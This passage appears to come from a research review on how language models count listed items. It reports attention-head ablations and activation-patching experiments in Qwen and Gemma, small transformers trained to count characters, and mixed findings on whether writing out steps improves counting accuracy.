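Shan and colleagues found a different pattern when their models used thinking mode, writing out reasoning before the answer. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the 12 groups. As the model listed the records, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. Disabling these heads raised the error rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while disabling random heads raised it by 10 and 7 points.

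The final count then came from the written list. Zeroing the activations of the original records left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, whereas zeroing those of the written list reduced it to 1% and 15%. Errors can still accumulate, because the model has to find every record. If it has a 2% chance of missing each one, it finds all 20 only about 67% of the time.

To test whether the models track their progress through a list, Shan and colleagues copied the activations of one listed item over those of the item before it. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, as they would if their position in the list had moved forward by one. The lists had no written numbers from which the models could have read their position. But the researchers acknowledge that the copied activations also contain the record, so a model could continue from the copied city to the next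 one in the passage without counting.

They also trained two small transformers to count certain characters in shuffled text. The model that first wrote out the matching characters reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly levelled off at 21%. The second model also developed broad attention in its first layer. At that layer, a head at the answer position can't yet have information about which characters to count, so it would have to collect characters in general, and later layers would select the relevant ones, as in inventory-based counting. The low accuracy shows that broad attention alone is not enough for exact counting.

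Results differ on how much writing out steps helps. When Ait Hou and colleagues made three of their models list the items first, accuracy rose to 97–100%, but Hasani and colleagues found little or no benefit for most models unless vertical bars divided the list. The prompts differed, since Hasani and colleagues only asked the model to count step by step. The items may matter too. A head can find the next city or word by its content, but identical apples in a list differ only in position. Giving each apple its own label would test this explanation.
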